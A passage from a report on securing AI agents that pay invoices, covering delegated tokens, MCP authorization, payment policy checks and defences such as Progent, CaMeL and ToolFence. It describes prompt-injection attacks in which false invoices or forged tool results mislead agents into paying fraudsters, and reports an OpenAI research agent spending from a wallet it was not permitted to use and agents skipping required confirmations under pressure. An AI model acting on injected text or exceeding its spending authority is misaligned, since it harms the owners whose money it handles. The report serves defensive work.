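The standard also has no general method for deciding whether one request asks for more than another, so each API needs its own rules for that. An application may also lack information about which details a particular bank requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata* (2026), a draft standard, would let an API refuse a call and return the missing details in a form that the application can put straight into its next request. This would save developers work, but if an API built those details from a misled agent's failed call, the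 owner's consent screen would show the fraudster's account number.

The source of the number in `creditorAccount` matters most. The number should come from the supplier's record, as in the sound version of `create_payment`. If the model copies it from a manipulated invoice instead, the owner sees the web host's name beside a stranger's account number, and few people know their suppliers' account numbers well enough to notice.

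### Recording on whose behalf the agent acts

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the `act` entry in the token. It is the standard for token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The new token can express delegation or impersonation. For delegation, the application presents the owner's token and the agent's, and receives a token that names the owner as the subject and the agent as the actor. An impersonation token names only the owner, so the API can't tell that an agent is involved.

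Payment systems should use delegation because the API can then refuse `approve_payment` to any token that names an agent as the actor, even when the subject is an owner with the approver's role. The log also records which agent made each payment.

Delegation is harder to secure when the chain includes more than one agent. If the invoice agent hands the job to a second agent, the new token can list the first as an earlier actor, but RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only, and an API should not base its decision on them. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards provide the building blocks but no consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organizations. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose rules for preserving and validating the whole chain in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token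 Exchange*, a draft whose contributors include staff of Oracle and JPMorgan Chase. Until the industry agrees on an approach, a company can set such rules for its own agents but can't assume that a supplier's systems will interpret the chain the same way.

### Making a stolen token useless elsewhere

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Audience limits and proof of possession restrict its use in different ways.

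An audience limit specifies the API for which the authorization server issued the token. Suppose the agent also uses a currency converter with a dishonest publisher. The application sends the converter a token with every call, and if the bank also accepted that token, the publisher could use it to make payments. With an audience limit, the token is valid only for the converter, so the bank refuses it.

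The limit does not help if a thief copies the bank's own token from a log and presents it to the bank. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, addresses this with proof of possession, or DPoP. As Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* explains, the authorization server ties the token to a public key, and the application has to prove that it holds the matching private key whenever it uses the token. To do this, the application signs a short statement that includes the time and the type and address of the request. A thief who has only the token can't sign a new statement because that requires the private key.

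DPoP does not cover the contents of the request, so a valid DPoP proof does not show that the payee or the amount is correct. It also offers little protection against an attacker who has taken over the computer running the application, because the attacker can make the application sign anything.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. A tool server that runs on the same computer as the agent should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a long-lived API key in a configuration file. Web-based servers that support authorization should follow the OAuth procedure, and several parts of it are then mandatory:

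- The application must use PKCE, and must stop if the authorization server does not support it.
- The application must name the server for which it wants the token.
- The tool server must check that each token names it as the audience, and must refuse all others.
- The tool server must not pass the agent's token on to another API. If a payment server calls the bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's authorization server.

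Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them. It also notes that limiting a token's audience depends on the authorization server's support. An application must always name its intended server, but an older authorization server may ignore the name.

The standards that the specification builds on do not include Rich Authorization Requests, token exchange or DPoP. Its access tokens are bearer tokens, and Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse-grained. A bank could require the stricter standards on its own server, but then some MCP applications might be unable to connect.

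The July revision refined authorization in six ways. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that none is fundamentally new and that they mostly clarify which party trusts which. One needs care in a payment system because it can let an agent accumulate permissions. When a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the application can request a new token, and it is supposed to ask for its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that needed permission to edit supplier records once on Monday may therefore still have it on Friday. This helps with long-running tasks, but a company would do better to keep dangerous, rarely used permissions on a separate connection and close it after use.

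### Macaroons

Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but can't remove any. Engineers call this attenuation. An application has to go back to the authorization server to narrow an ordinary OAuth token, but the holder of a macaroon can narrow it alone. This is convenient when one agent gives another a small part of its authority.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the company's payment server has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for preparing payments:

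```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "prepare payments, macaroon 4471")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "supplier = web host")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ €1,200")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "before 17:00 today")
```

The server computes s0 and gives it to the application. The application adds the three restrictions, each time using the previous code as the key for the next. It then gives the agent the four pieces of text and s3, but not the earlier codes.

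The agent can add a fourth restriction by using s3 as the key. To remove the time limit, it would need s2, which it can't derive from s3. When the agent presents the macaroon, the server recomputes the chain from K and allows the call only if the codes match and the call meets every restriction. Adding a line that permits €5,000 has no effect, because the €1,200 limit still applies.

The scheme fails if the agent can obtain the earlier codes, since s0 has no restrictions. A limit on the amount also applies to each call separately, so the server still has to track payments to limit the total. A thief can use a stolen macaroon until it expires, unless one of the restrictions requires proof of a private key.

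Zhou and Zhang's survey covers CAPMAS, a system that selects scopes by how well their meaning matches the task and then issues macaroons. The selection may depend on a language model, which can select broader scopes than the task needs, but no agent further down the chain can widen them.

### Leaving the credential with a custodian

If a custodian holds the payment credentials, a thief who copied everything the agent has would get its conversations but not the credentials. In SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the user approves a standardized description of one operation. The custodian then checks that the approval is valid and executes the matching operation itself.

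The releaser in the supplier company's role table is a simple custodian, because only the releaser holds the connection to the bank. SUDP ties each approval to a single operation, whereas MiniScope has the user grant whole scopes.

A custodian that serves many agents holds all their credentials, so a break-in there is much worse than a break-in at one agent. The description of the operation also has to contain every detail that matters. If it names the web host but omits the account number, the custodian can send the money to somebody else and still match the description the owner approved.

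### A valid token in a misled agent's hands

Audience limits, proof of possession and custodians make it hard for an outsider to use the agent's authority. Narrow tokens and macaroons prevent the agent from exceeding that authority. A misled agent can still misuse a valid token within the token's limits, and none of these measures detects that.

Suppose the agent holds a token for payments of up to €2,000 to any approved supplier. A false invoice in the cleaning firm's name leads it to pay €1,400 that nobody owes. The token is genuine and has the correct audience, and the DPoP signature is valid because the agent's own application made it. The theft from Grok's wallet followed the same pattern, so better protection for its private key would not have prevented it.

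Narrower tokens reduce the possible damage. With a token for one payment of €1,200 to the web host's account on file, the worst a misled agent can do is roughly to pay too early or pay a bill that the company disputes. But something has to set the payee and the amount before the authorization server issues the token. If they came from a manipulated invoice and the owner didn't notice, the server issues a valid token for paying the fraudster.

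### Passwords, outside agents and the banks

In late 2026, many people were giving their agents the worst credential in the table, their own login. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, described outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts at major US banks. The customers had usually shared their logins willingly, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to do things nobody had asked for.

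According to Mills, Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", so its block seems to be a precaution.

Bank of America emailed its customers to ask them not to share usernames or passwords with outside services, including AI agents. The bank warns those who do that "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Keverenge adds that this does not override federal protections for genuinely unauthorized transfers. It is less clear whether a payment counts as unauthorized when the customer gave the agent access and a fraudster then misled the agent.

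Six banks had already jointly warned about shopping agents in September. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report, names them as NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. The risks they listed included agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want rules requiring disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, more transparency about how agents decide, and safeguards for customer data.

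The banks' strongest argument for blocking agents is that they often can't tell which ones are legitimate. Mills reports that many banks can't determine whether an agent's activity follows the user's wishes, and one executive said it was hard to distinguish an authorized agent from one that had broken in. With a shared password, the bank receives the same login in both cases. It can't limit the agent's payments without limiting the customer's, and it may face a dispute over money it sent on apparently valid instructions.

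Supporters of open access argue that customers should be able to choose the software that manages their money. A bank that admits only its own assistant also makes it harder for customers to use an agent that compares the bank's fees with a competitor's. The six banks accept part of this argument. In their report, they support letting consumers and merchants choose their AI shopping services freely, and they want different systems to work together. Several executives also told Axios that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

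Blocking agents also creates a security risk. If a bank offers agents no authorized access, customers who want to use one have a reason to share their passwords, which the bank is trying to prevent. Since banks have trouble telling bots from people, a block will tend to catch agents that identify themselves and miss those that imitate human visitors.

Most banks allow AI agents read-only access or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. This is a sensible first step because a misled agent with read-only access can't send money, though it can still leak what it reads. The agent also can't pay bills, so read-only access won't satisfy customers who want an agent to do that.

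The banks are right about passwords, but they have a weaker case for barring agents from payments altogether. Lodderstedt and colleagues modelled their payment example on transfers that several open banking initiatives already define, so the format for a limited payment token exists. A bank that issued such tokens would know which agent was requesting a payment, on whose behalf, and which payment the customer had approved. It would still need a rule for who bears the loss when a customer approves a payment that a manipulated agent proposed.

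## Checking each payment call before it executes

A token for a single payment tightly limits what a misled agent can do, but many agents need broader credentials. An agent told to pay whatever is due this week chooses the payments itself, so its credential has to cover all of them. The company then needs a policy check, which is deterministic code that allows or denies each payment call before it executes.

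### The check, step by step

In the invoice-paying company, the natural place for the check is the releaser, the small program that alone holds the connection to the bank. The tests in `create_payment` can stay as an early warning. But money moves when the releaser sends a transfer, so the decisive test belongs there:

```
release_payment(payment_id)
    caller  = the party this credential belongs to, or refuse
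    policy  = the current policy for that caller, or refuse
    payment = this company's saved payment with that number, or refuse

    refuse unless the payee is an approved supplier and the saved
        account number matches the one on file
    refuse unless the currency is the euro
    refuse unless 0 < amount ≤ €2,000

    in one indivisible step:
        refuse if the records show a transfer or a reservation
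            for this invoice
        refuse if today's transfers + reservations + amount > €10,000
        reserve the amount under the invoice number

    send the transfer to the bank

    if the bank confirms it:      record the transfer as made
    if it certainly did not go:   cancel the reservation
    if the outcome is unknown:    keep the reservation, ask the bank

    on any error before sending:  refuse
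```

A company that wants a person to approve some or all payments adds a test for that approval.

The payee test includes the account number to guard against attacks like the cleaning firm's false notice. The currency test is needed because a cap of 2,000 allows far larger payments in bitcoin than in yen.

The duplicate test uses the invoice number as its key. Many payment services instead recognize repeats by an identifier that the caller must attach to every retry of a request. Zhou and Zhang point out that this works less well for agents. After a timeout, an agent may change the arguments, split the payment in two or switch to another tool, and the repeat then no longer carries the old identifier. The invoice number stays the same in all three cases, so the test can still detect the repeat.

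A timeout also leaves the company unsure whether the bank made the transfer. If the bank had made it and the releaser cancelled the reservation, the agent could spend the same €1,400 of allowance again. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that budgets agents' use of computing resources. In such cases, the system counts the full reserved amount as used unless it has a better measurement, and it cancels a reservation only if it can confirm that the operation never started.

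If the check refuses a payment whenever it hits an error, an outage of the policy database will delay legitimate payments, such as one to a cleaning firm. Allowing payments when the check hits an error would be worse, because anyone who could crash it could then make unchecked payments.

### Outside the model, on every route to the money

The same rules could go into the agent's instructions, and the agent would follow them most of the time. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, measured what happens when a user resists them. Concordat is a Python library that offers a model only the tools permitted at the current stage of a conversation. The test used 50 airline tasks and required the agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. When the agent first asked for confirmation, simulated customers told it to stop asking and just do it.

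When the rule to get a customer's yes before changing a booking was only in the instructions, Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without one in 29 of 128 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. When Concordat withheld the booking tools until the customer's message contained a yes, neither model made any unapproved changes. The design guarantees this result because the same keyword test unlocks the tools and scores the runs. The failures without Concordat are more informative. Haiku broke no rules when customers were cooperative, so a company that tested its agent only on such customers would have concluded that the instruction was enough. Enforcing the rule did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed.

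The check also has to cover every way the agent can spend money, because a check on the agent's own payment tool doesn't stop it from using another wallet it can access. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a crypto trading app in June 2026. To test the app, the model had to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. It failed to get free tokens, so it used a funded wallet that it had no permission to spend from. The tokens had little real value, and no attacker was involved.

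The supplier company may have several routes around the check, such as a card saved in the agent's browser, a bank key in a configuration file, or an older version of the payment API that is still running. The company can block these routes by keeping each payment credential only where the check runs. Payments sent any other way then fail because they lack a credential.

### Progent, a policy language for tool calls

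The rules in `release_payment` are specific to one company. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, offer a general language for such rules and software that applies them to every tool call an agent makes. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each one allows or forbids calls to a named tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. In simplified notation, a policy for an agent with a `send_money` tool might read:

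```
forbid send_money when amount > 2000
allow  send_money when recipient in [cleaning firm's account,
                       stationer's account, web host's account]
allow  list_invoices always
```

For each tool call, Progent collects the rules for that tool. It tests the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. A payment of €3,000 to the web host matches the forbid rule, so Progent blocks it even though the web host is on the list. A payment of €1,400 to a stranger's account matches no rule, so Progent blocks it by default. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can continue its task.

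Progent uses a language model to write the policy for each task because writing them all by hand would be tedious. The model writes the first version from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an outsider wrote. It proposes updates as the agent learns more, and text written by an attacker could influence those updates. Progent therefore compares each proposal with the current policy using an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. An update takes effect automatically if it allows no call that the current policy blocks, and otherwise needs approval. A company can also set fixed rules that take priority over anything the model writes.

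On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The test simulated a careless user by approving every proposed expansion. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval. The attack success rate was 2.5 percent with the first policy and no updates, and zero when a person reviewed the policies. GPT-4o is an old model and AgentDojo's attacks are public, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to current agents and attackers.

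Open-ended payment requests are hard for this design to handle. If an employee asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week, the initial policy can't include any payees because the agent hasn't read the invoices yet. After reading them, the model proposes expanding the policy to allow payments to the accounts printed on them. The agent can't pay anyone until somebody approves the expansion, and an approver who doesn't compare account numbers will add any fraudster's account to the policy. A fixed rule that lists the approved suppliers' accounts avoids this problem, which is one reason to take the allowlist from the company's records rather than from the task.

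Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the call being checked. They can cap a single payment at €2,000, but they can't add up the day's payments or detect a second payment of the same bill, because both require a record of earlier calls. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They also warn that the easiest way to install Progent, as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, does not cover tools built into the agent.

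### APort Vault: 4,371 attacks with and without a check

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is the largest test of a payment check. Between March and August 2026, a public contest offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending money to payees outside its policy. The contestants wrote 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight companies, completing nearly 226,000 runs that used either the attacker's last message alone or the whole sequence. In one set-up, every transfer the model requested went to the bank, while in the other a deterministic check first compared each transfer with the policy.

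Each attack belonged to one of five policy levels:

| Level | What the policy permits | Runs in which the model requested a payment, without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any payee, up to $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three payees, up to $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One payee, up to $500, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | One payee, up to $1,000, with caps, a duplicate key and an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

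A request is not necessarily a mistake. At Level 4, the agent had instructions to process documented transfers to the approved payee, and nearly all the requests at that level named that payee.

Levels 2 to 4 permit some payees and forbid others, so only they test the check. Money went to a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Not every run finished in both set-ups, but the result is similar across the 68,970 matching pairs, where money went to a forbidden payee in 105 runs without the check and in none with it.

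The check denied only 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it received at these levels, so it did not reach zero by blocking everything. It denied 148 because of the payee and the rest because of an invalid amount, a limit or a missing audit code. It also added little delay. Uchibeke had earlier measured a median of 53 milliseconds per check, while typical runs took 8 to 67 seconds depending on the model.

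Attempts by the same contestant tend to be similar, so Uchibeke bases the margin of error on the 790 sessions behind these runs. If the check failed in 0.38 percent of sessions, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 790 sessions. The failure rate per session is therefore probably below 0.38 percent, if future attackers resemble the contestants.

The study's design limits what these results show. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, the company that makes the check. The bank was simulated and had a single transfer tool. The study counts transfers to payees outside the list, which the check forbids, so a working check with a correct policy has to score zero. The experiment could have exposed a bug in the check and did not, but it doesn't show how often companies write wrong policies or leave a way round the check. At Level 4, the check also required a code that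 APort's published policy does not enforce, so that result applies to a stricter version. Every request came from an attack, so the study can't show how many honest payments the check would block.

In the runs without the check, five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden payee at Levels 2 to 4, so the check made no measured difference for them. All 140 bad transfers came from 24 sessions, and 67 of them came from a single session. In 112 of the transfers, the attacker had forged a result from the bank's own verification tool to make the payee appear verified. This trick worked on seven models, and it also got a free ticket from the fictional travel agent Varda. The check compares the payee with the list and ignores the conversation, so a forged result does not affect it.

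Level 5 is a simpler test because its policy permits no payments. The model was instructed to call the transfer tool and assured that a guard would intercept the call. Without the check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs ended in a payment, compared with none of the 20,109 runs with it.

With the check switched on, 25,370 runs at Levels 2 to 4 ended in a payment, and each had begun with a message from someone trying to extract money. The payees were all on the list, but the check did not test whether anybody owed them the money.

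### How much a company can lose within its caps

Suppose the worst has happened at the supplier company. A fraudster's account number is on file for the cleaning firm, false invoices keep arriving, and payments under the caps go out without a person's approval. The caps still limit the loss:

```
loss ≤ the smaller of   the account balance
                 and    the daily cap × calendar days touched

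calendar days touched ≤ ⌈T⌉ + 1
```

*T* is the time in days until somebody stops the agent, and ⌈*T*⌉ is *T* rounded up. The extra day is needed because the allowance resets at midnight. Five payments of €2,000 at 23:58 and five more at 00:01 add up to €20,000 in three minutes, and all ten comply with a cap of €10,000 a day.

A spending limit may not reset at midnight in the company's own time zone. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the documentation for limits on cards issued through Stripe, all date-based limits start at midnight UTC, which is one or two in the morning in Paris, depending on the season.

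A rolling cap, which counts the preceding 24 hours, removes the extra day:

| Time until somebody stops the agent | Most it can lose, calendar-day cap | Most it can lose, rolling 24-hour cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| Friday 18:00 to Monday 9:00 | €40,000 | €30,000 |
| One week | €80,000 | €70,000 |

A rolling cap helps most when the company reacts quickly. Over a week, it reduces the possible loss by only an eighth. The bigger problem is that €10,000 a day is far more than a company with three small suppliers needs. If the company added a cap of €5,000 per calendar month, no figure in the table would exceed €10,000, and losses could reach that amount only if the fraud straddled the end of a month. A person would then have to review any unusually large but legitimate bill.

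A cap limits the size of a payment, whatever caused it. Nik Pash built a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde to turn $50,000 into $1 million. In February 2026, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency). Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that it sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, worth roughly $442,000. The recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. Observers suspect a misplaced decimal or an interface error, and the agent may not have been manipulated beyond being asked for money. A $500 cap would have limited the loss to $500 in any case. Hua and colleagues note that software can check such a transfer against a cap or a list of recipients without establishing anyone's intent.

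If the agent had misplaced a decimal point, a cap that relied on the agent's own figure for the value might still have let the transfer through. The check should take the amount from the final transaction and the price from an independent source.

### Simultaneous requests and negative amounts

Caps can fail when several requests arrive at once. Suppose the company has paid out €8,000 today and two agents each request €2,000 at the same time. The check on each request reads a total of €8,000, calculates that the payment would bring it to €10,000, which is within the cap, and approves it. The company has now spent €12,000. At the start of the day, 40 simultaneous requests for €2,000 each would empty the €80,000 account if every check read a total of zero.

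This is why `release_payment` checks the total and reserves the money in one indivisible step, which ordinary databases support. The second request then fails because the first has already reserved the money. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to APIs, computes the day's spending from payments already settled or consumed. On its own, that sum omits any payment that another request is about to make.

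Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, measured the problem with budgets for model fees, which work the same way. When several agents drew on one shared budget without a lock, they exceeded it in 30 of 30 trials. They never exceeded it in three versions that prevented simultaneous access, including a simple counter with a lock. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, all from public software projects, so the failure also occurs outside the laboratory. Payments are easier to control than model fees in one respect, because an invoice states its amount in advance. The price of a model's answer depends on its length, so Khan's default method had to reserve four to six times the actual cost.

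Card limits are less exact. Stripe adds up card spending on a best-effort basis with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so several charges within that time could each be approved against an outdated total. Tips and fees that merchants post later can also push a card over its limit. A company that gives its agent a virtual card should treat the limit as approximate, and keep little money behind the card if even a small overspend would be a problem.

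Separate caps for several agents add up, so two purchasing agents with a limit of one item each can buy two. Concordat avoids this by having an agent transfer part of its own budget whenever it hands work to another, so the two can never spend more than the original total.

Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, which let agents increase their own budgets. If an agent with $10,000 handed over a budget of minus $5,000, the subtraction left it with $15,000. The software that ran the agents also failed to stop them when their dollar budget reached zero. Sikaroudi disclosed both bugs and fixed them in version 0.0.4.

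The arithmetic in a payment check is simple, so developers may not think to test it with absurd values. `release_payment` requires the amount to exceed zero because a recorded payment of minus €2,000 would otherwise lower the day's total and make room for another real payment under the daily limit. Developers should test the check with negative, missing, non-numeric and enormous amounts before connecting it to a bank.

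### Payments that a correct policy permits

Even a correct policy with exact caps lets a permitted payee overcharge or charge twice. If the cleaning firm invoices €1,900 for a job that normally costs €1,400, the payment passes because it is under the cap and goes to the right account. If the firm sends a second invoice for the same week under a new number, the duplicate test misses it.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks that involved buying data on small budgets from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The payments were real transfers of USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Of 960 runs, 175 failed, and nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once.

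Two simple traps accounted for 79 percent of these incidents. Models accepted a quote above the seller's listed price in 60 of 343 cases. When a seller demanded a second payment for something already bought, the models paid in 52 of 108 cases. Performance varied widely, even between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The three best models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, failed only one task each and made no payment or budget errors. Each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service used to call the models.

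Checking spending against a budget does little to catch such errors, as one of the tasks shows. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had each made 12 purchases when a seller asked them to pay $0.001 again for a company filing. Opus refused, bought the document from another seller for $0.010 and passed, having spent $0.022 in total. Sonnet paid the improper repeat charge and failed, having spent $0.013. Both totals were within the $0.024 budget.

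A policy check can catch both traps if it has the right records. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each purchase with past receipts and each quote with the listed price before the agent pays. The supplier company could store the agreed price of a weekly clean and refuse any invoice above it. It could also check for duplicates by supplier and week as well as by invoice number. Like the rule that matches invoices to purchase orders, these checks would leave a few legitimate invoices for a person to review.

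Pointless purchases are harder to catch because nothing is wrong with the payment itself. The benchmark also had research questions, for which the models bought live data. On one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro made eight purchases for $0.060 and ran out of turns before answering. On another, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches for a total of $0.030. Sol's answer scored 100 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero. A check on payees, prices and budgets would have given no basis for treating Luna's purchases differently from Sol's.

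## Tracking where the payee and amount came from

Suppose the supplier company's agent pays the cleaning firm €1,400. The amount is under both caps, nobody has paid the invoice before, and the account number matches the one on file, so every test in `release_payment` passes. But last week, while the agent could still edit supplier records, it copied that number from the fraudster's invoice into the firm's record, so the payee test compared the fraudster's number with itself. To catch the fraud, software has to track where the number on file came from.

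If a payment tool accepts an account number from the model, as `send_money(account, amount)` does, the model can copy a fraudster's account number directly from an invoice into a payment.

### Labels that travel with values

Information-flow control labels each value with its source, carries the label through every computation, and checks it before the value reaches a sensitive operation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

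The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Any result computed from an untrusted value is untrusted too:

```
label(f(a, b)) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

T ⊔ T = T      T ⊔ U = U      U ⊔ U = U
```

A finer scheme labels each value with everyone who could have written it, and a result takes the names from all its inputs. If the owner wrote a purchase order and the cleaning firm wrote the invoice, the difference between the two totals is labeled with both names. Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read a value. A result computed from two secrets can then be read only by people who may read both. Software can use these labels to stop an agent from emailing suppliers' account numbers to an outsider.

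The policy can set a different requirement for each argument of a tool call. For example, FIDES can require that the recipient of a message come from a trusted source while accepting untrusted text in the message itself.

Language models complicate this because nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced an answer. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. Under the simplest design, one invoice in the conversation would make every later tool call untrusted, and a rule requiring trusted payments would block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only the variables' names, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents.

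### The supplier payment, value by value

For the invoice-paying company, the policy could read:

```
allow send_money(account, amount) if
    account comes only from the supplier's record
    and somebody has confirmed that entry in the record
    and amount comes from the invoice or the purchase order
    and amount ≤ what remains unpaid on the purchase order
```

The amount may come from the invoice because the cleaning firm knows what it is charging. If the purchase order is for €1,400, an invoice for €1,900 fails the check. The rule for the account number is stricter because a wrong number would send the whole payment to a stranger.

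The record itself also needs labels. If the database stores an account number without its source, a number that went in as "from an invoice" comes out as "from the supplier's record", and the policy accepts it. This is what went wrong in the €1,400 payment. The company's functions for proposing and confirming a bank change close this gap if they keep labels as well:

1. When the agent calls `propose_bank_change`, the database labels the new number "from an invoice".
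2. The purchasing clerk phones the cleaning firm on a number that was on file before the notice arrived. A phone number printed on the notice has the same source as the bank details, so it can't confirm them.
3. If the firm confirms the change, the clerk calls `confirm_bank_change`, and the software relabels the number as confirmed by that clerk.

Relabelling the number in the last step is an endorsement, which Zhou and Zhang define as permission for lower-trust data to influence a protected decision. The clerk's role already allows the clerk to make this endorsement. If an agent could endorse values on its own, the invoice could again influence the decision.

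### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with a strict division of work between two models. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. The model that has tools never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools handles that text instead.

An employee asks the agent to pay the cleaning firm's latest invoice. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

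1. **Planning.** The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and nothing else. It writes a short program, here in simplified form:

```
invoice  = latest_invoice("cleaning firm")
amount   = reader("What is the total?", invoice)
supplier = get_supplier("cleaning firm")
send_money(supplier.account_number, amount)
```

2. **Running the program.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program line by line. It stores the invoice in a variable with a label for its source. The planning model doesn't see the contents.
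3. **Reading the invoice.** The second model, `reader`, receives the invoice and the question. Text in the invoice could make it return a wrong total, but it has no way to call `update_supplier`.
4. **Carrying the labels.** The interpreter labels `amount` as coming from the invoice and the account number as coming from the supplier's record.
5. **Checking the payment.** Before it executes `send_money`, the interpreter compares the labels with the policy.

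The fixed program and the label check stop different attacks. An instruction in the invoice to edit the supplier's record fails because the program has no line that edits it. But the planning model might reasonably have written a line that uses `reader` to find which account to pay. The call would then return the fraudster's account number from the false notice, the program would run as planned, and only the label check would stop the payment. A company that installed CaMeL without writing a policy would have no protection against that version of the fraud.

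### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In the first results, from 2025, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than filtering the agent's tools, marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after that text. According to Louck and colleagues, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by several percentage points.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but generally find greater drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. Without attacks, that version completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran CaMeL with the Qwen3-max model and also recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo. Compared with using no defence, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.3 to 43.1 percent and increased the average time per task from 6.3 to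 81.7 seconds. That delay matters little for invoices that an agent pays overnight, but it would annoy a shopper.

Both papers propose rival systems, so the researchers had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set out to extend CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, but still found a substantial drop in task completion. On a benchmark of multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

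Part of the drawback is that the planning model writes the program before seeing any data, so it has to know the exact format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added those formats to the tool descriptions. Most of the remaining failures occurred when a result showed that the task needed an extra step the program didn't contain.

Better models may reduce this drawback, but they also need the protection less. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Nearly all of that improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, although the attacks were not tailored to it.

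Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any label policies, so their figures leave out the drop in completed tasks that a company making payments would have to accept. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking set.

### ToolFence's rules on argument sources

ToolFence tracks sources without dividing the agent in two. The agent reads invoices and calls tools as usual, and a separate program checks where the sensitive arguments of each call came from.

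Before the agent starts, an isolated model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. It sees the request and a reviewed list of tools, but no outside text. For each call, it sets a limit on the number of uses and puts every argument under one of three rules:

- **Attested:** the value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record fixed beforehand.
- **Derived:** the value must appear in the output of a named tool that has already run in the current session.
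- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because it is not sensitive.

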